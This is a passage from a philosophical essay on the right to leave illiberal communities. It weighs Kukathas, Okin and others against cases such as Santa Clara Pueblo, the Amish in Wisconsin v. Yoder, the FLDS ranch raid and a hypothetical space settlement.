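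In *Martinez*, this would let the Pueblo refuse to admit Audrey but require it to give her some help, such as an educational loan. Spinner-Halev objects that she would still be an outsider in her own home. He also thinks the divorce proposal could hurt some of the women it is meant to help. Husbands have more control over divorce under Jewish law, and some might refuse to grant one if it cost them more. So the two kinds of authority are harder to separate than they seem, because someone who controls a woman's status can use that control to bargain over her money.

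### Is the choice only between intervening and letting people leave?

Zucker thinks most participants in this debate have offered minority women two poor choices. The state can intervene, perhaps by jailing their husbands and fathers, or it can stay out and tell unhappy members to leave the community. She argues that people see only these choices because they treat the state as uninvolved in oppression inside minority groups, when it has often helped cause that oppression.

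Canada had a rule much like the Santa Clara ordinance. Under an 1869 law, women with Indian status who married men without it lost that status, along with their treaty rights and permission to live on reserves. Zucker says this was not a long-standing Indigenous tradition. Parliament ended the marriage rule in 1985, but some discrimination against women's descendants remained in the registration rules until 2019. Many bands, which had few resources left and mostly male leaders, did not want to restore what the women had lost. The government helped to create this problem, so it can hardly meet its duty by pointing out that the women may leave.

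This doesn't show that the United States caused the Santa Clara ordinance. The Pueblo's council passed it four years after the Secretary of the Interior approved the tribe's constitution. Zucker's approach would require investigating whether federal policy contributed to the rule, and looking for remedies suited to the findings.

She proposes what she calls *gradational exit*, letting a member withdraw from a particular practice or part of community life without leaving altogether. The state would help by removing obstacles to services such as legal aid, welfare and family courts. Among Bedouin communities in Israel, this could help a woman resist or leave a polygamous marriage, whereas imprisoning her husband might leave her and her children with no support.

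South Africa took a middle course in reforming customary law. Colonial courts and officials had written down a version of that law that treated women as permanent minors, unable to own property or make contracts in their own names. A 1998 law, passed after public consultations, gave wives property rights and equal custody rights. Most participants in the consultations wanted polygamy to remain legal, partly because a ban could leave existing wives unprotected. The law allowed it but required a man who wanted another wife to ask a court to approve a contract dividing the family's property.

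Zucker is right that states can do more than punish people or keep exit available. Her account is a little unfair to Spinner-Halev, who had already written that the state is not just a bystander and had proposed educating and employing women. Gradational exit also depends on the community's response. If a woman stops taking part in one ritual and the elders expel her, outsiders still have to decide whether to overrule them.

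### A community that no longer depends on a state

Much of this argument concerns groups living inside a state that has wronged them. A settlement that held its own share and had no surrounding state would not be in that position.

If a settlement's share were secure, outsiders couldn't move in and outvote its people, so it would already have the external protection that Kymlicka thinks minorities need. He says that where groups treat each other fairly, insisting on human rights is entirely appropriate, since the weak are otherwise at the mercy of powerful people in their own communities. A fair division of resources would therefore strengthen his case for enforcing liberties inside the settlement, as long as its people had good reason to trust the enforcer.

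Spinner-Halev's case for restraint would weaken too, because a group that founded its settlement freely and received a fair share has no oppressor. A people who had suffered under governments on Earth might still distrust an enforcer controlled by those governments. Spinner-Halev also assumes that members of a small tribe can easily see how people in the surrounding society live, which might not be true on a remote world.

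Kukathas would find the settlement close to the ideal he describes in *The Liberal Archipelago*. He would let the 900 supporters govern the 100 dissenters much as they pleased, but he also requires a wider society that is open to people who leave. Without a surrounding state, somebody would have to provide that society.

Okin's argument counts most heavily against letting communities hold shares. A woman in an ordinary country may find a job or a court that her family's elders don't control, but in a settlement that holds every unit, the same few men might control both. Giving her her own share would limit their power, though relatives could still press her to pool it. If communities do hold shares, Okin's view suggests making equal rights a condition of keeping them, and Green's suggests adding a court that the majority does not appoint.

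Shachar's proposal needs a second authority to share power with the settlement. This could be a *guarantor*, an authority above all communities that enforces the right of exit. The settlement could decide who belonged, and the guarantor could decide what people took with them when they left or were expelled. That would have helped the expelled Hutterites, but it would not have let them stay.

On Zucker's view, whoever divided the resources would share responsibility for the result. Giving all 1,000 units to a council would make every dissenter dependent on it. They could instead leave each settler a small reserve, so that she could pay for a lawyer, or for food if the council cut off her supplies, without having to move away. If each of the 1,000 settlers kept 0.05 units, the reserves would take 50 units and leave the 950 that the project needs. If each kept 0.1, the project would be 50 units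 short. The council might still expel anyone who used her reserve to defy it, so the guarantor would have to decide whether to allow such expulsions.

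## The right to leave and the ability to leave

Kukathas would not have the guarantor make this decision. He thinks a council may expel anyone and make any rules it likes, as long as it forces nobody to stay. Some liberals ask for even less. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, mentions Michael Oakeshott and John Gray, who would leave communities alone if they behaved with basic civility and did not, for example, incite hatred of outsiders. But Kukathas relies on the right to leave more than other theorists do. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, compares three writers with very different ideas about culture. All three think people need a right of exit, but only Kukathas claims outright that it is enough to prevent communities from oppressing their members.

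The idea is ancient. In Plato's *Crito*, which *Rights of Exit* cites, Socrates refuses to escape from prison before his execution. Any adult who disliked Athens could have taken his property and gone elsewhere, he reasons, so by staying all his life he agreed to obey its laws. A modern version, applied to communities, runs roughly as follows:

1. A member who is free to leave and stays accepts the community's rules.
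2. Rules that a member accepts do not wrong her.
3. Outsiders may interfere only to protect someone whom the rules wrong.
4. A member is free to leave if nobody would forcibly stop her.

If all of this is true, a guarantor only has to make sure that no one is prevented from leaving. Kukathas himself requires a little less than members' acceptance of the community's authority. He describes the right of exit as a right to repudiate authority. No community may hold anyone against her will, so its authority over a member lasts until she rejects it, even if she has never thought about it or approved of it. He therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone consented, but it is then less clear why a member's silence should stop outsiders from helping her.

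### Fatima, Meliha and Meghan

Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, who lives in a village where her main role is to be a wife and mother. She has accepted this and doesn't want to live anywhere else. He thinks she is free because she may leave, even if she doesn't know that she could.

Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, reply that Fatima is an easy case because she is content. They imagine another woman, Meliha, whose husband makes every decision for her except on matters like what to cook and when to clean. Meliha thinks her life is unjust and finds her community's outlook morally outrageous. She stays only because people have misled her into thinking there is nowhere she could live differently. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but it would be very strange to say she accepts the rules.

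Now suppose that Meliha learns of a better place. She would probably die on the way there, and if she survived, she wouldn't know how to live outside a closed community. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that she isn't free to leave unless at least one alternative offers her a reasonably good life. They are asking for *effective exit*, which means that a person actually has the knowledge, the means and the destination she needs to leave.

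Kukathas points out that every choice has costs. An employer who raises a worker's wages makes quitting more expensive for her, and nobody thinks the employer has done anything wrong. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Meliha's community has made all her alternatives miserable through its deliberate practices. In the exit condition from the settlement of 1,000, a pay rise increases *b*, the value of staying, while keeping someone ignorant of the outside world increases *c*, the cost of going. Both keep people in, but only the pay rise does so by making someone better off. Some communities increase both *b* and *c*, for example by giving members excellent care for life and teaching them no skill that anyone elsewhere would pay for.

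A third example is meant to cast doubt even on Fatima's freedom. Meghan is a judge who convicts a defendant in good faith after an intelligence agency has hidden evidence from her. She follows her own judgment, but the agency has decided what that judgment will be. If someone has similarly kept Fatima from learning about other ways to live, her contentment is weak evidence that she is free. This argument is persuasive when someone hides information to control another person's choice, but less so if the people in Fatima's village simply don't know much about cities.

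Kukathas's deeper reply is that the majority have consciences too. Some of them sincerely believe that dissenters are in error and that the group must hold together, and he thinks respecting freedom of conscience includes letting people reject it as a value. Baccarini and Perhat answer that this majority is claiming a right to decide how other people live by their own consciences. If conscience entitles the majority to keep dissenters ignorant, they ask, why doesn't it also entitle the majority to lock the gates, or to attack a neighbouring island whose people they consider sinful?

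Kukathas could say that any community can refrain from force without agreeing on what makes life good, whereas people disagree about what a person needs to know before leaving and what counts as a decent life elsewhere. Baccarini and Perhat borrow an answer from the political philosopher Brian Barry, who argues that people everywhere recognise certain things as bad, including pain, hunger and loss of liberty. This minimum doesn't depend on liberal values, but it is low, because a place could be free of all these evils and still offer a devout woman nothing she would want to leave home for.

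### Girls, women and the chance to leave

Meliha is invented, but Okin thought many real women were in a similar position. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argues that women are often much less able than men to leave the groups they grew up in. Their families may give them less schooling than their brothers, marry them off young, and raise them to put other people's expectations before their own plans. By the time a woman is old enough to object, she may have several children, no qualifications and a strong feeling that leaving would be wrong.

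Okin, as quoted in Ben-Porath's *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (2010), says that any liberal defence of group rights must let the individual's right to leave override them. But she objected that a brother and sister can hold the same formal right when only the brother can use it. Leaders who worry about losing members therefore have more reason to please the men.

Kukathas returned to the subject in a chapter, *Exit, freedom, and gender* (2012). According to *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple* (Martínez Vera, 2013), a critical law thesis, he argues there that the state should intervene only as a last resort, because intervening may make things worse, and that reform should come from inside the group. He admits that this won't satisfy everybody, but thinks no other proposal would either.

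He also answers Okin by arguing that the worse a woman's situation is, the stronger her incentive to leave. This is only partly right, because mistreatment lowers *b*, but the practices Okin describes tend to raise *c* as well. Suppose a dissenter in the settlement starts with a *b* of 0.4 and a *c* of 0.2, so she needs more than 0.6 units to leave. If the council bars women from training, and this lowers *b* by 0.1 and raises *c* by 0.3, she now needs more than 0.8, so she is less likely to leave even though her life has got worse.

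Kukathas quotes an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman who longed to escape her country's customs. She wrote that she could have broken with tradition if she had not loved her parents so much. Her letter supports both sides of the argument. No government could remove that kind of tie, and it would be horrible to try. But staying out of love for her parents does not mean that a woman accepts her community's rules about women.

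### What staying shows

In *Beyond exit rights*, Weinstock (2005) questions the inference that people who stay in a group consent to how it treats them, an inference he says dominates the philosophical literature. On this view, if nothing objectively prevents a woman from leaving and she stays despite harsh treatment, the state should infer that she values membership more than an end to the treatment.

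Even when this inference is correct, it doesn't show that she accepts the treatment. Her choice was between staying with the harsh treatment and leaving to escape it. She may prefer to stay without it, but nobody has offered her that option. Audrey Martinez wanted to stay at Santa Clara Pueblo more than she wanted to leave, but she still went to court to change its membership rule. Similarly, someone who keeps a job despite unpaid overtime hasn't agreed that her employer owes her nothing for it.

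The same problem affects arguments about the authority of states. *Revitalizing Consent*, a law article, rejects the idea that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it or by voting, but argues that rights of exit can make a state less coercive, even if they can't make it fully consensual. Most of the objections don't defeat this more modest claim. The daughter on Alexander's conservative Christian island is better off with a free ticket than without one, whether or not staying would have shown that she consented.

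Fagan argues that some people can't leave their community because their sense of themselves depends on belonging to it. He accepts that an ordinary right of exit may help someone whose community forbids her to do something or threatens to banish her if she does it, but he thinks it does much less for these people. He relies on Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands, who have the same legal right to divorce as other married women. They have generally grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage is what makes her a mature woman. If a woman leaves an abusive husband, her parents may refuse to take her back because of the shame.

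One Hindu woman whom Fagan quotes compared her culture to the blood in her veins, but in the same statement she condemned the "false 'honour'" that it expected her to uphold. She could evidently criticise a way of life she felt deeply attached to, and Fagan accepts that testimony like hers shows that some women can reflect on their lives and change them. Her words are better evidence that women lose a great deal by leaving than that some can't imagine it. Either way, they are a reason not to assume that a wife consents because she stays.

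### Would an open border excuse a government?

*Rights of Exit* argues that even if every member really could leave, other rights would still be necessary. Green observes that churches, families and universities restrict their members in ways that would obviously be unjust if a state did the same, and that members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". Few people would accept this answer from a government. The freedom to emigrate would not justify a country in abolishing free speech and fair trials.

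Kukathas replies that people may freely take on large risks. Green thinks this misses the point, because Kukathas has to show that leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving one's country that members need no other rights. That claim is plausible for a golf club, but not for a Hutterite colony. A member who leaves the colony can lose her home and work on the same day, whereas an emigrant usually keeps her savings. A settlement that governs its own planet would effectively be a state, so the comparison between leaving a group and leaving a country would be strongest there.

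In an early essay, Kukathas also said that communities would have to respect liberal prohibitions on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Green finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of Kukathas's argument. If a right to leave is sufficient protection, the prohibition adds nothing, and if it isn't, he needs to explain why members should have this protection and no others. Kukathas's later position is more consistent but much harsher. Baccarini and Perhat quote him admitting in 2002 that the physical oppression of women could continue in the order he favours.

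### Which costs may a government remove?

Exit can be effective even if leaving has some cost. Ben-Porath cites Jacob Levy's remark that a culture people could leave without any cost would not be a culture at all. This raises the question of which costs outsiders may do something about. Brian Barry gave an influential answer in *Culture and Equality* (2001), which sorts the costs of leaving by their origin. *Intrinsic* costs are part of losing membership itself. *Associative* costs arise because other people lawfully choose to have nothing more to do with the leaver. *External* costs are further losses that the group imposes, which a state may forbid.

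Excommunication is mostly an intrinsic cost. A Catholic who can no longer receive communion has lost something only her church can give. A court could perhaps order a priest to hand her the bread, but that would not restore her standing in the church.

Losing a job is usually an external cost. If a factory owner fires a machinist because she has left his church, he punishes her for something unrelated to her work, and a law against religious discrimination can forbid it. But if a church dismisses a priest who has stopped believing in God, he loses a job that depended on his membership. This distinction works well in a country with many employers, but it would work badly in a settlement that owned every workplace and described them all as part of its religious mission. The colony rules that leave departing members with nothing raise the same difficulty about property.

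Shunning is harder to classify. When a woman's friends stop visiting her because they disapprove of her leaving, they are using the same freedom of association that allowed her to leave, and nobody should force them to see her. But some communities make shunning a rule and punish members who break it. Her brother may want to visit but stay away because he fears the elders will shun him too. The state still shouldn't order him to see her. It might stop the elders from punishing him if he does, though Kukathas would say that the elders are also entitled to choose their associates.

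Barry's scheme helps decide what a government may forbid, but it doesn't measure how much anyone suffers. Losing all her friends may hurt a woman far more than losing her job, even if her friends acted lawfully. So a government could abolish all the external costs of leaving and still have no good reason to conclude that everyone who stayed did so willingly.

### Who should make leaving possible?

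Ben-Porath thinks minimal rights of exit are little more than lip service. But she worries that serious attempts to make exit effective, such as changing a community's inheritance rules, could destroy the way of life that other members value. She proposes that the wider society concentrate on *entrance paths*, her term for help for adults and older teenagers who have already left.

Ben-Porath discusses former members of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some young men left by choice, while the leader sent others away. One of them, Franky, stopped believing the leader's teachings in his late teens and left, which cut most of his ties to his family. Many of these "lost boys" went on to struggle with unemployment or drugs. Ben-Porath doesn't think the state should have changed the sect's practices for Franky's sake, because he simply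 changed his mind. She thinks it should have helped him after he left, much as it might help an immigrant, with things like legal independence, health care and a place at a community college. Another member, Teresa, had a baby at 17, apparently fathered by a relative twice her age. If Teresa wants to leave because of abuse, Ben-Porath thinks the state must help her do it.

Spinner-Halev suggested that Hutterite colonies set aside a few thousand dollars for each person who leaves. Ben-Porath thinks the public should pay instead, since the colony loses a member and the wider society gains one. This seems fair to the colony. In the settlement of 1,000, however, generous outside aid could reward the majority for driving dissenters out. Entrance paths also don't help someone like Meliha, who has never heard of the society that would welcome her.

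The philosopher Michael Otsuka would put more of the duty on communities. In his version of the archipelago, people may found illiberal and even theocratic societies, but each society must prepare its young people to make informed choices and to live well elsewhere. Baccarini and Perhat prefer this to Kukathas's scheme but think it is unstable. Otsuka admits that these duties could threaten illiberal societies' survival, so their leaders would have good reason to evade them. A central authority could enforce the duties, but Baccarini and Perhat doubt that the result would differ much from an ordinary liberal state.

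Outsiders can also obstruct exit. Macklin (2024) argues in *Exit Rights, Seamless Borders and the New Carceral State* that the human right to leave any country is quietly eroding, because European Union states that don't want certain migrants use exit restrictions in the countries those migrants come from or pass through. Neighbouring settlements that didn't want the 100 dissenters could similarly pay the council to stop them from leaving.

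### When leaving changes a community

People who dislike how a group behaves can leave it or try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options *exit* and *voice* in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. The two can work together. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* explains that departures can signal dissatisfaction and lead a group to change, and that leaders may listen more carefully to critics who could leave.

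A threat to leave works only on leaders who would lose something if the member left. This would be true of the settlement's majority if each dissenter could take a full unit. The leader of the polygamous sect needed fewer young men than young women, so a young man who threatened to leave had no bargaining power.

Departures can also make a bad organisation worse. One of Hirschman's main examples was the Nigerian railways, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries and stopped complaining, while public money protected the railways from the loss of revenue. Heins (2020) summarises Hirschman's main argument as being that people with choices rarely seek improvements and simply leave.

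Suppose the settlement's charter lets a tenth of its 1,000 members force a review of any rule. The 100 dissenters are just enough. If ten of them leave, the other 90 are only about 9% of the remaining 990 and can no longer force a review. The first to leave will probably be the most confident and employable, as they were in the kibbutzim, and if Okin is right, many of them will be men. The women who stay will then have fewer allies in pressing the same complaints.

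Some recent political writers still prefer exit to voice. *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014) explains that exit is attractive because it is quick and peaceful, while voice requires persuading people and building coalitions. It connects this preference with seasteading (building new societies at sea), federalism and Archipelago, but notes that splitting groups into ever smaller ones isn't always practical. *Exit Left* argues that people need information and money to escape abusive spouses, tyrannical bosses and corrupt politicians, and that these resources also strengthen their voices. An employee with six months' savings can complain about her boss more safely than one who needs her next paycheck.

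Trent MacDonald studies *non-territorial exit*, in which people would leave a government's authority without moving house. This could suit someone like Audrey Martinez, who wanted to stay where she was, but it wouldn't help the dieters on Alexander's island, whose rule only works if it covers everyone in the room. Graham (2021), discussing a book by Ilya Somin, raises a related problem with free movement. Some groups maintain shared benefits, such as herd immunity or an unusual degree of altruism, that people who don't contribute can undermine.

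### How many people leave?

Alexander doubts that many islanders would use their free tickets, and observes that few Americans move for political reasons. Moving within the United States is legal and fairly cheap, so this is some evidence that people put up with governments they dislike to keep their jobs and friends. It may also mean that the differences between American states are too small to be worth a move.

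The Amish are a harder test because their communities regulate most of a member's life. By common estimates, around 85% or more of people who grow up Amish join the church as adults. Researchers often use church directories, which list households and their children, to count how many of the grown children have become members. This can miss families who have moved away or whose churches don't take part.

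When people leave also matters. The Amish baptise adults, and they generally shun people who leave after baptism but not those who never joined. Retention figures therefore mostly reflect decisions people make before the heaviest penalty applies, which makes them better evidence that people stay willingly than similar figures for baptised members would be. But someone who has grown up Amish has usually left school early and knows few outsiders, so leaving before baptism is still hard.

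Low departure rates alone don't show whether a community is happy or hard to leave. Suppose two settlements let leavers take nothing with them, and outsiders offer each leaver 0.5 units. In the first, life is good (*b* = 0.9) and leaving is easy (*c* = 0.1). In the second, life is miserable (*b* = 0.2) and leaving is very hard (*c* = 0.8). Members of either would need more than 1 unit to leave, so nobody leaves either settlement.

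One way to tell the miserable settlement from the happy one is to make leaving easier and see whether people go. If *c* fell to 0.1 in the miserable settlement, its members would need only 0.3 units and would leave, while everyone in the happy one would stay even if *c* fell to zero. The Mexican land reform was roughly this kind of test, and migration rose once households no longer risked losing their land. High departure rates are also ambiguous, because they may reflect misery, easy exit or, as with some of the lost boys, a leader who throws people out.

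Researchers could also ask members whether they want to leave, but a woman who fears shunning may not answer truthfully, and Meliha could not say she would prefer a place she had never heard of.

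## Children and others who cannot yet choose to leave

A girl born in Meliha's village may be even less able to leave than Meliha. She never joined the community or agreed to its charter, and she may not know that people live differently elsewhere. The adults who teach her what to want may be the people she needs to escape. If she tells a stranger at nine that she is happy, the stranger can't easily tell whether she has a good home or has learned that unhappy girls are wicked.

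Even someone who thinks that adults accept a community's rules by staying needs a separate account of what the community may do to its children. Yet communities have more at stake with children than with anyone else, because a community that can't pass on its way of life will die with its present members unless it attracts converts.

### The daughter on the Christian island

Alexander calls protecting children UniGov's most important task. In the text reproduced in Slate Star Codex Abridged, he offers four remedies to an atheist, lesbian daughter on a conservative Christian island.

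Alexander starts with the free ticket from a UniGov embassy. This barely affects the community's ability to pass on its faith, because parents can teach whatever they like and the island loses only children who already want to go. But he sets no minimum age. If a nine-year-old can fly away after a quarrel, her parents can't really bring her up, and if she has to wait until she is 18, the ticket doesn't help her while she is a child. The capital admits anyone who comes, but a young child would also need a family there to look after her.

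UniGov punishes anyone who uses even slight coercion to keep a daughter on the island. A father who locks his 17-year-old in her room is clearly coercing her. It is harder to say whether a mother is coercing her by weeping and telling her she will go to hell, since the mother may sincerely be trying to save her. If UniGov punishes such warnings, ordinary religious teaching puts the whole island at risk. If it punishes only force and threats of force, the parents can pass on their religion, but the daughter has to withstand the guilt by herself.

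Alexander recognises that a child may be too young to know she can escape, or may believe that she is evil for wanting to. He therefore adds "pretty strict laws on child-rearing", but doesn't say what they would forbid. Most religions could survive a ban on beating children or marrying them off. A ban on telling children that homosexuality is a sin might spare the daughter years of misery, but it would also stop her parents from teaching part of their faith. Such laws have a great advantage over a ticket because they can protect a child who never asks for help.

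Every child has to take a class from a UniGov representative, which teaches her about the other communities, what Alexander calls a basic non-brainwashed view of the world, and where to go if she wants to leave. The list of communities begins with the capital and ends with the offer of a ship to anyone who can gather enough companions. The class overrides Alexander's rule that each island decides how much outside information to let in, so a community that bans televisions still has to admit the teacher. Christians who expect their children to meet unbelievers could probably accept this, but it would be much harder for a community that considers separation from the world part of its religion.

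### Feinberg's open future

In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known argument for limiting what parents may do. He held that children have *rights-in-trust*, adult freedoms that a child can't use yet but that other people can violate in advance. For instance, a two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so later. On this view, parents may not close off important choices before their child is old enough to make them.

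Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2014), objects that Feinberg's argument doesn't specify which choices to protect. On a strong reading, parents must leave a child with as many options as possible. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. A father who declines to have his baby baptised there closes an option for good, but few people would say he wrongs her. A moderate reading, under which children should have a reasonable range of skills and options, is more plausible, but somebody then has to decide what is reasonable, and the right itself provides no standard for deciding.

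Millum also rejects the inference from adults' right to autonomy to a similar right for children. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now, and a small child can't yet make autonomous decisions. Adults also have no right to stop other people from influencing their preferences by fair means, so parents who teach a child their values don't violate a right she will have as an adult. Brainwashing a child until she can't think for herself is different, because it damages her capacity to become autonomous.

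These objections seem right about most of education, but they do less to excuse parents who sign a contract committing their daughter's share to the settlement's project forever. Such a contract would still bind her at 30, when she has every right to make her own decisions. The objections also don't justify underage marriage. Millum's later paper, *No right to an open future*, argues that the justified claims people make in the name of Feinberg's right to an open future can rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

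### In defence of parents

The political theorist William Galston thinks that liberalism exists to protect diversity, and that valuing choice above everything else threatens that diversity. According to Ben-Porath, he opposes using schools to make children more autonomous, because they could carry the habit into their private lives and find it harder to live by their deepest beliefs. He thinks that enforcing the basic rights of citizenship and a right of exit "suitably understood" will usually be enough. But if "suitably understood" means that people can actually use the right, children may need some of the schooling he wants to avoid.

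Ben-Porath applies a similar argument to Orthodox Jewish girls whose education prepares them for homemaking and shields them from secular influences. Compulsory lessons in questioning their way of life could make them undesirable as wives in their community, and devout parents might move them to private schools or teach them at home. She accepts that these girls will have fewer careers to choose from but doesn't think this violates their human rights. She argues that schools should teach children what they need to take part in society as equal citizens, and she relies on her entrance paths for the rest.

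Her practical worry would matter less in the archipelago, where UniGov could send its teacher to every home. Her moral argument would still apply, but it is easier to accept when a girl has learned some mathematics and a language that outsiders speak. A woman who starts learning both at 20 has much to learn before she can use a community college. This is a bigger problem for women than for men because, as Okin points out, families often give girls less schooling than boys.

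### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

Three fathers from Amish churches in Green County, Wisconsin, stopped sending their children to school after the eighth grade. The children were 14 and 15, and state law required them to attend until 16. A county court fined each father $5. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection of religious freedom barred the state from making the fathers comply.

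The Amish wanted their teenagers to learn farming and housekeeping at home and to prepare for adult baptism. An expert witness, John Hostetler, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their communities. The majority weighed this against the loss of one or two years' schooling for children who were already receiving a practical education. But the majority stressed that the Amish had lived this way for three centuries, and doubted that many other groups could make such a good case. They also said that people who withdrew from society for secular reasons, as the writer Henry Thoreau did, would not qualify, so a new settlement founded on a secular philosophy would probably have lost.

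Wisconsin argued that children who later left the Amish would need the extra schooling. The majority called this speculative and said that hard-working, self-reliant people could find jobs. That is a good answer to the fear that leavers would end up on welfare, but a much weaker one to the concern that they could not live as they wished. Justice White, who voted with the majority, pointed out that some might want to become physicists or ballet dancers. Justice Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30% of its members, and reports of losses as high as 50% elsewhere.

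Douglas dissented in part because he thought the Court should not exempt the parents without asking the children. He argued that if a child was mature enough to have a view and wanted to go to high school, the state might well be able to overrule her parents. Frieda Yoder had testified that she left school because of her own religious beliefs, so Douglas agreed with the judgment for her father. Nobody had asked Vernon Yutzy or Barbara Miller, and he wanted new hearings for them. The majority replied that the children were not parties to the case and that Wisconsin had never claimed that they wanted to attend, and it left open what should happen if a child did want to.

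Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, uses the case to show what happens to a 15-year-old who is denied the right to decide on her education. Barbara was denied that right in law, but she might have made the same choice as her father, and asking her would have been better than guessing. However, Frieda gave her answer at her father's trial, where disagreeing with him would have taken great courage, so Douglas was probably too quick to treat her answer as decisive.

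### Can anyone introduce the alternatives neutrally?

The majority in *Yoder* also observed that forcing Amish teenagers into high school for two more years would largely influence, and perhaps determine, their religious future. Defenders of religious communities can say the same about Alexander's class. Someone has to choose which islands to describe and in what order, and Alexander puts the capital first. More fundamentally, a teacher who presents Christianity as one item on a list treats it as something to choose, whereas the parents believe that it is true and that everyone ought to obey it. Living by a faith without ever having thought of it as one option among many is also a way of life, and the class may make it impossible for a student.

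Feinberg hoped that a neutral state could expose a child to the largest and most random assortment of influences. It is hard to see why a random mixture would be neutral, and a child who got her morals that way would be worse off than one whose parents taught her to be kind. But keeping her home from school isn't neutral either, because if two more years of school would shape her religious future, so would two years of farm work among believers.

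UniGov therefore can't avoid influencing children, but it can limit how much it influences them. It could teach them in a short lesson that other islands exist, that nobody may hold them by force once they are old enough to leave, and where the embassy is. This would interfere much less than a course that trains them to doubt their parents, whether an official or an AI teaches it. The daughter's parents would still object to her learning that some women live happily with women, and it is hard to give her useful information about her alternatives without telling her that.

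### The Yearning for Zion ranch

In 2008 Texas carried out a rescue at the Yearning for Zion ranch that nobody inside the community seems to have requested. The ranch belonged to the same polygamous sect that had sent away the "lost boys". *Hundreds of Children Removed From FLDS Compound* (Smith, 2008) reported that someone claiming to be a 16-year-old girl at the ranch called a family-violence shelter in late March, and that police and child-protection investigators went in on 3 April. *Committee Considers FLDS Raid* (Austin Chronicle, 2009) adds that the caller said she had been forced to become the seventh wife of a 50-year-old man. Officials never found her, and the call was probably a hoax.

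Adults and children at the ranch refused to reveal the children's ages or family relationships, according to Quimbee's case summary of *In re Texas Department of Family and Protective Services*. The state eventually removed 439 children and young women, which Ben-Porath notes went against the stated wishes of some of the women.

Mothers went to court to get their children back from the state. An appeals court ruled for them, and the Texas Supreme Court let the decision stand. According to LexPlug's summary, *In Re Texas Department of Family & Protective Services*, the main ruling required the state to have specific evidence of danger to each child's physical health or safety, and a general belief that the community's culture was dangerous was not enough. A companion case, the Texas Supreme Court's *In Re Texas Department of Family and Protective Services* (2008), concerned three mothers and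 13 children, ten of them under 13 and the others girls aged 13, 16 and 17. Three justices dissented in part in both cases.

That December the state's child-welfare department concluded that 12 girls had "spiritually" married adult men when they were between 12 and 15, and that seven of them had children. It classed another 262 children as neglected because their parents knew about sexual abuse in the household and did not protect them, the Southeast Missourian reported. *FLDS Attack Report by Texas Child Welfare Authorities* (Winslow, 2008) reports that a spokesman for the sect called the findings as fraudulent as the telephone call. But the state's concern is hard to dismiss, because in 2011 a Texas jury convicted the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting girls of 12 and 14, as the Texas Observer's *No Refuge* notes.

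Some of the children were in much more danger than others. The 12 girls who had been in underage marriages were under 3% of the people the state removed, but Youth Today's *Eldorado Investigation* points out that they were more than a quarter of the 43 girls aged 12 to 17. NCCPR's *Self-justifying claptrap from Texas CPS* (2008) argues that taking more than 400 children from everyone they knew was itself abuse. This is a serious objection to removing a toddler because older girls were at risk, but a weaker one to removing a 13-year-old girl from a community that was marrying off girls her age.

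These girls might never have asked an embassy for help, so a guarantor would have to be able to protect a child from serious danger even if she said she wanted to stay. It would need evidence about that particular child, which the community's beliefs alone wouldn't provide. An adult who refuses rescue has a much stronger claim to be left where she is, but the authorities can still prosecute a man who abused her when she was a child without taking her away.

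### Who should hold a child's share?

A free ticket gets the daughter off the island but leaves her with nothing to live on. Suppose the settlement's 1,000 founders hold one unit each and form 500 couples, each with one child. Giving every child a full unit would take 500 units, but the settlement can spare only 50 without abandoning its project. Each couple could instead divide its two units equally between the parents and child, giving the child about 0.67. The children's units would total 333, and if nobody may spend them until the children grow up, only 667 would be left for a project that needs 950.

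In return, a girl who, like the settlement's original dissenters, needed more than 0.6 units to leave could go as an adult without anyone's help. If she had a brother, though, each of them would get only half a unit, which wouldn't be enough for her to leave.

The people who first divide the resources could reserve some for children not yet born. That would protect girls from large families, but communities with many children would gain at the expense of those with few, especially if most of the children later pooled their shares. Drexler's single distribution avoids this, but the atheist daughter's parents could then leave her nothing.

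Parents could hold a child's share in trust for her. They usually know best what she needs, but they might also use the trust to punish her for losing her faith. The paper *Special Agents* argues that if children are persons, parental authority needs a justification, because we would call such authority between adults oppression. Vallentyne (2003), in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing*, argues that biological parents have no special right to raise their children, and that the right belongs to anyone whose having it is suitably in the child's best interest. If the same is true of control over a child's property, parents should lose that control when they use it to keep her from leaving. A sensible rule might let them spend the income on her food and schooling but forbid them to sell the share or pledge it to the project.

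If the settlement holds everything, it can feed and educate all the children equally however many siblings they have, and the project can go ahead. But 50 spare units divided among 500 children gives each only 0.1, so a girl who wanted to leave would need more than half a unit from outsiders. She might also depend on later votes, like Alaska Natives born after their land claims settlement. The usual defence of a small portable share is that members knew the terms when they joined, but she never chose to join. A charter could reasonably owe something to everyone who grew up there, even if it gave nothing to someone who joined at 40.

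### When should a wish to leave count?

Children can have a right to be heard from an early age, but that right doesn't by itself let them decide. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, lets a child who can form her own views express them in all matters affecting her. If a seven-year-old tells an embassy that she wants to leave, officials should find out why, because she may be angry about a chore or she may be in danger.

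Douglas thought the test for teenagers should be maturity, and he cited psychologists who found that 14-year-olds come close to adults in moral and intellectual judgment. Ben-Porath supports laws like Utah's emancipation statute, which in some circumstances lets runaway and homeless minors become legally independent. Legal independence matters because a teenager without a guardian may not be able to get a job or medical care.

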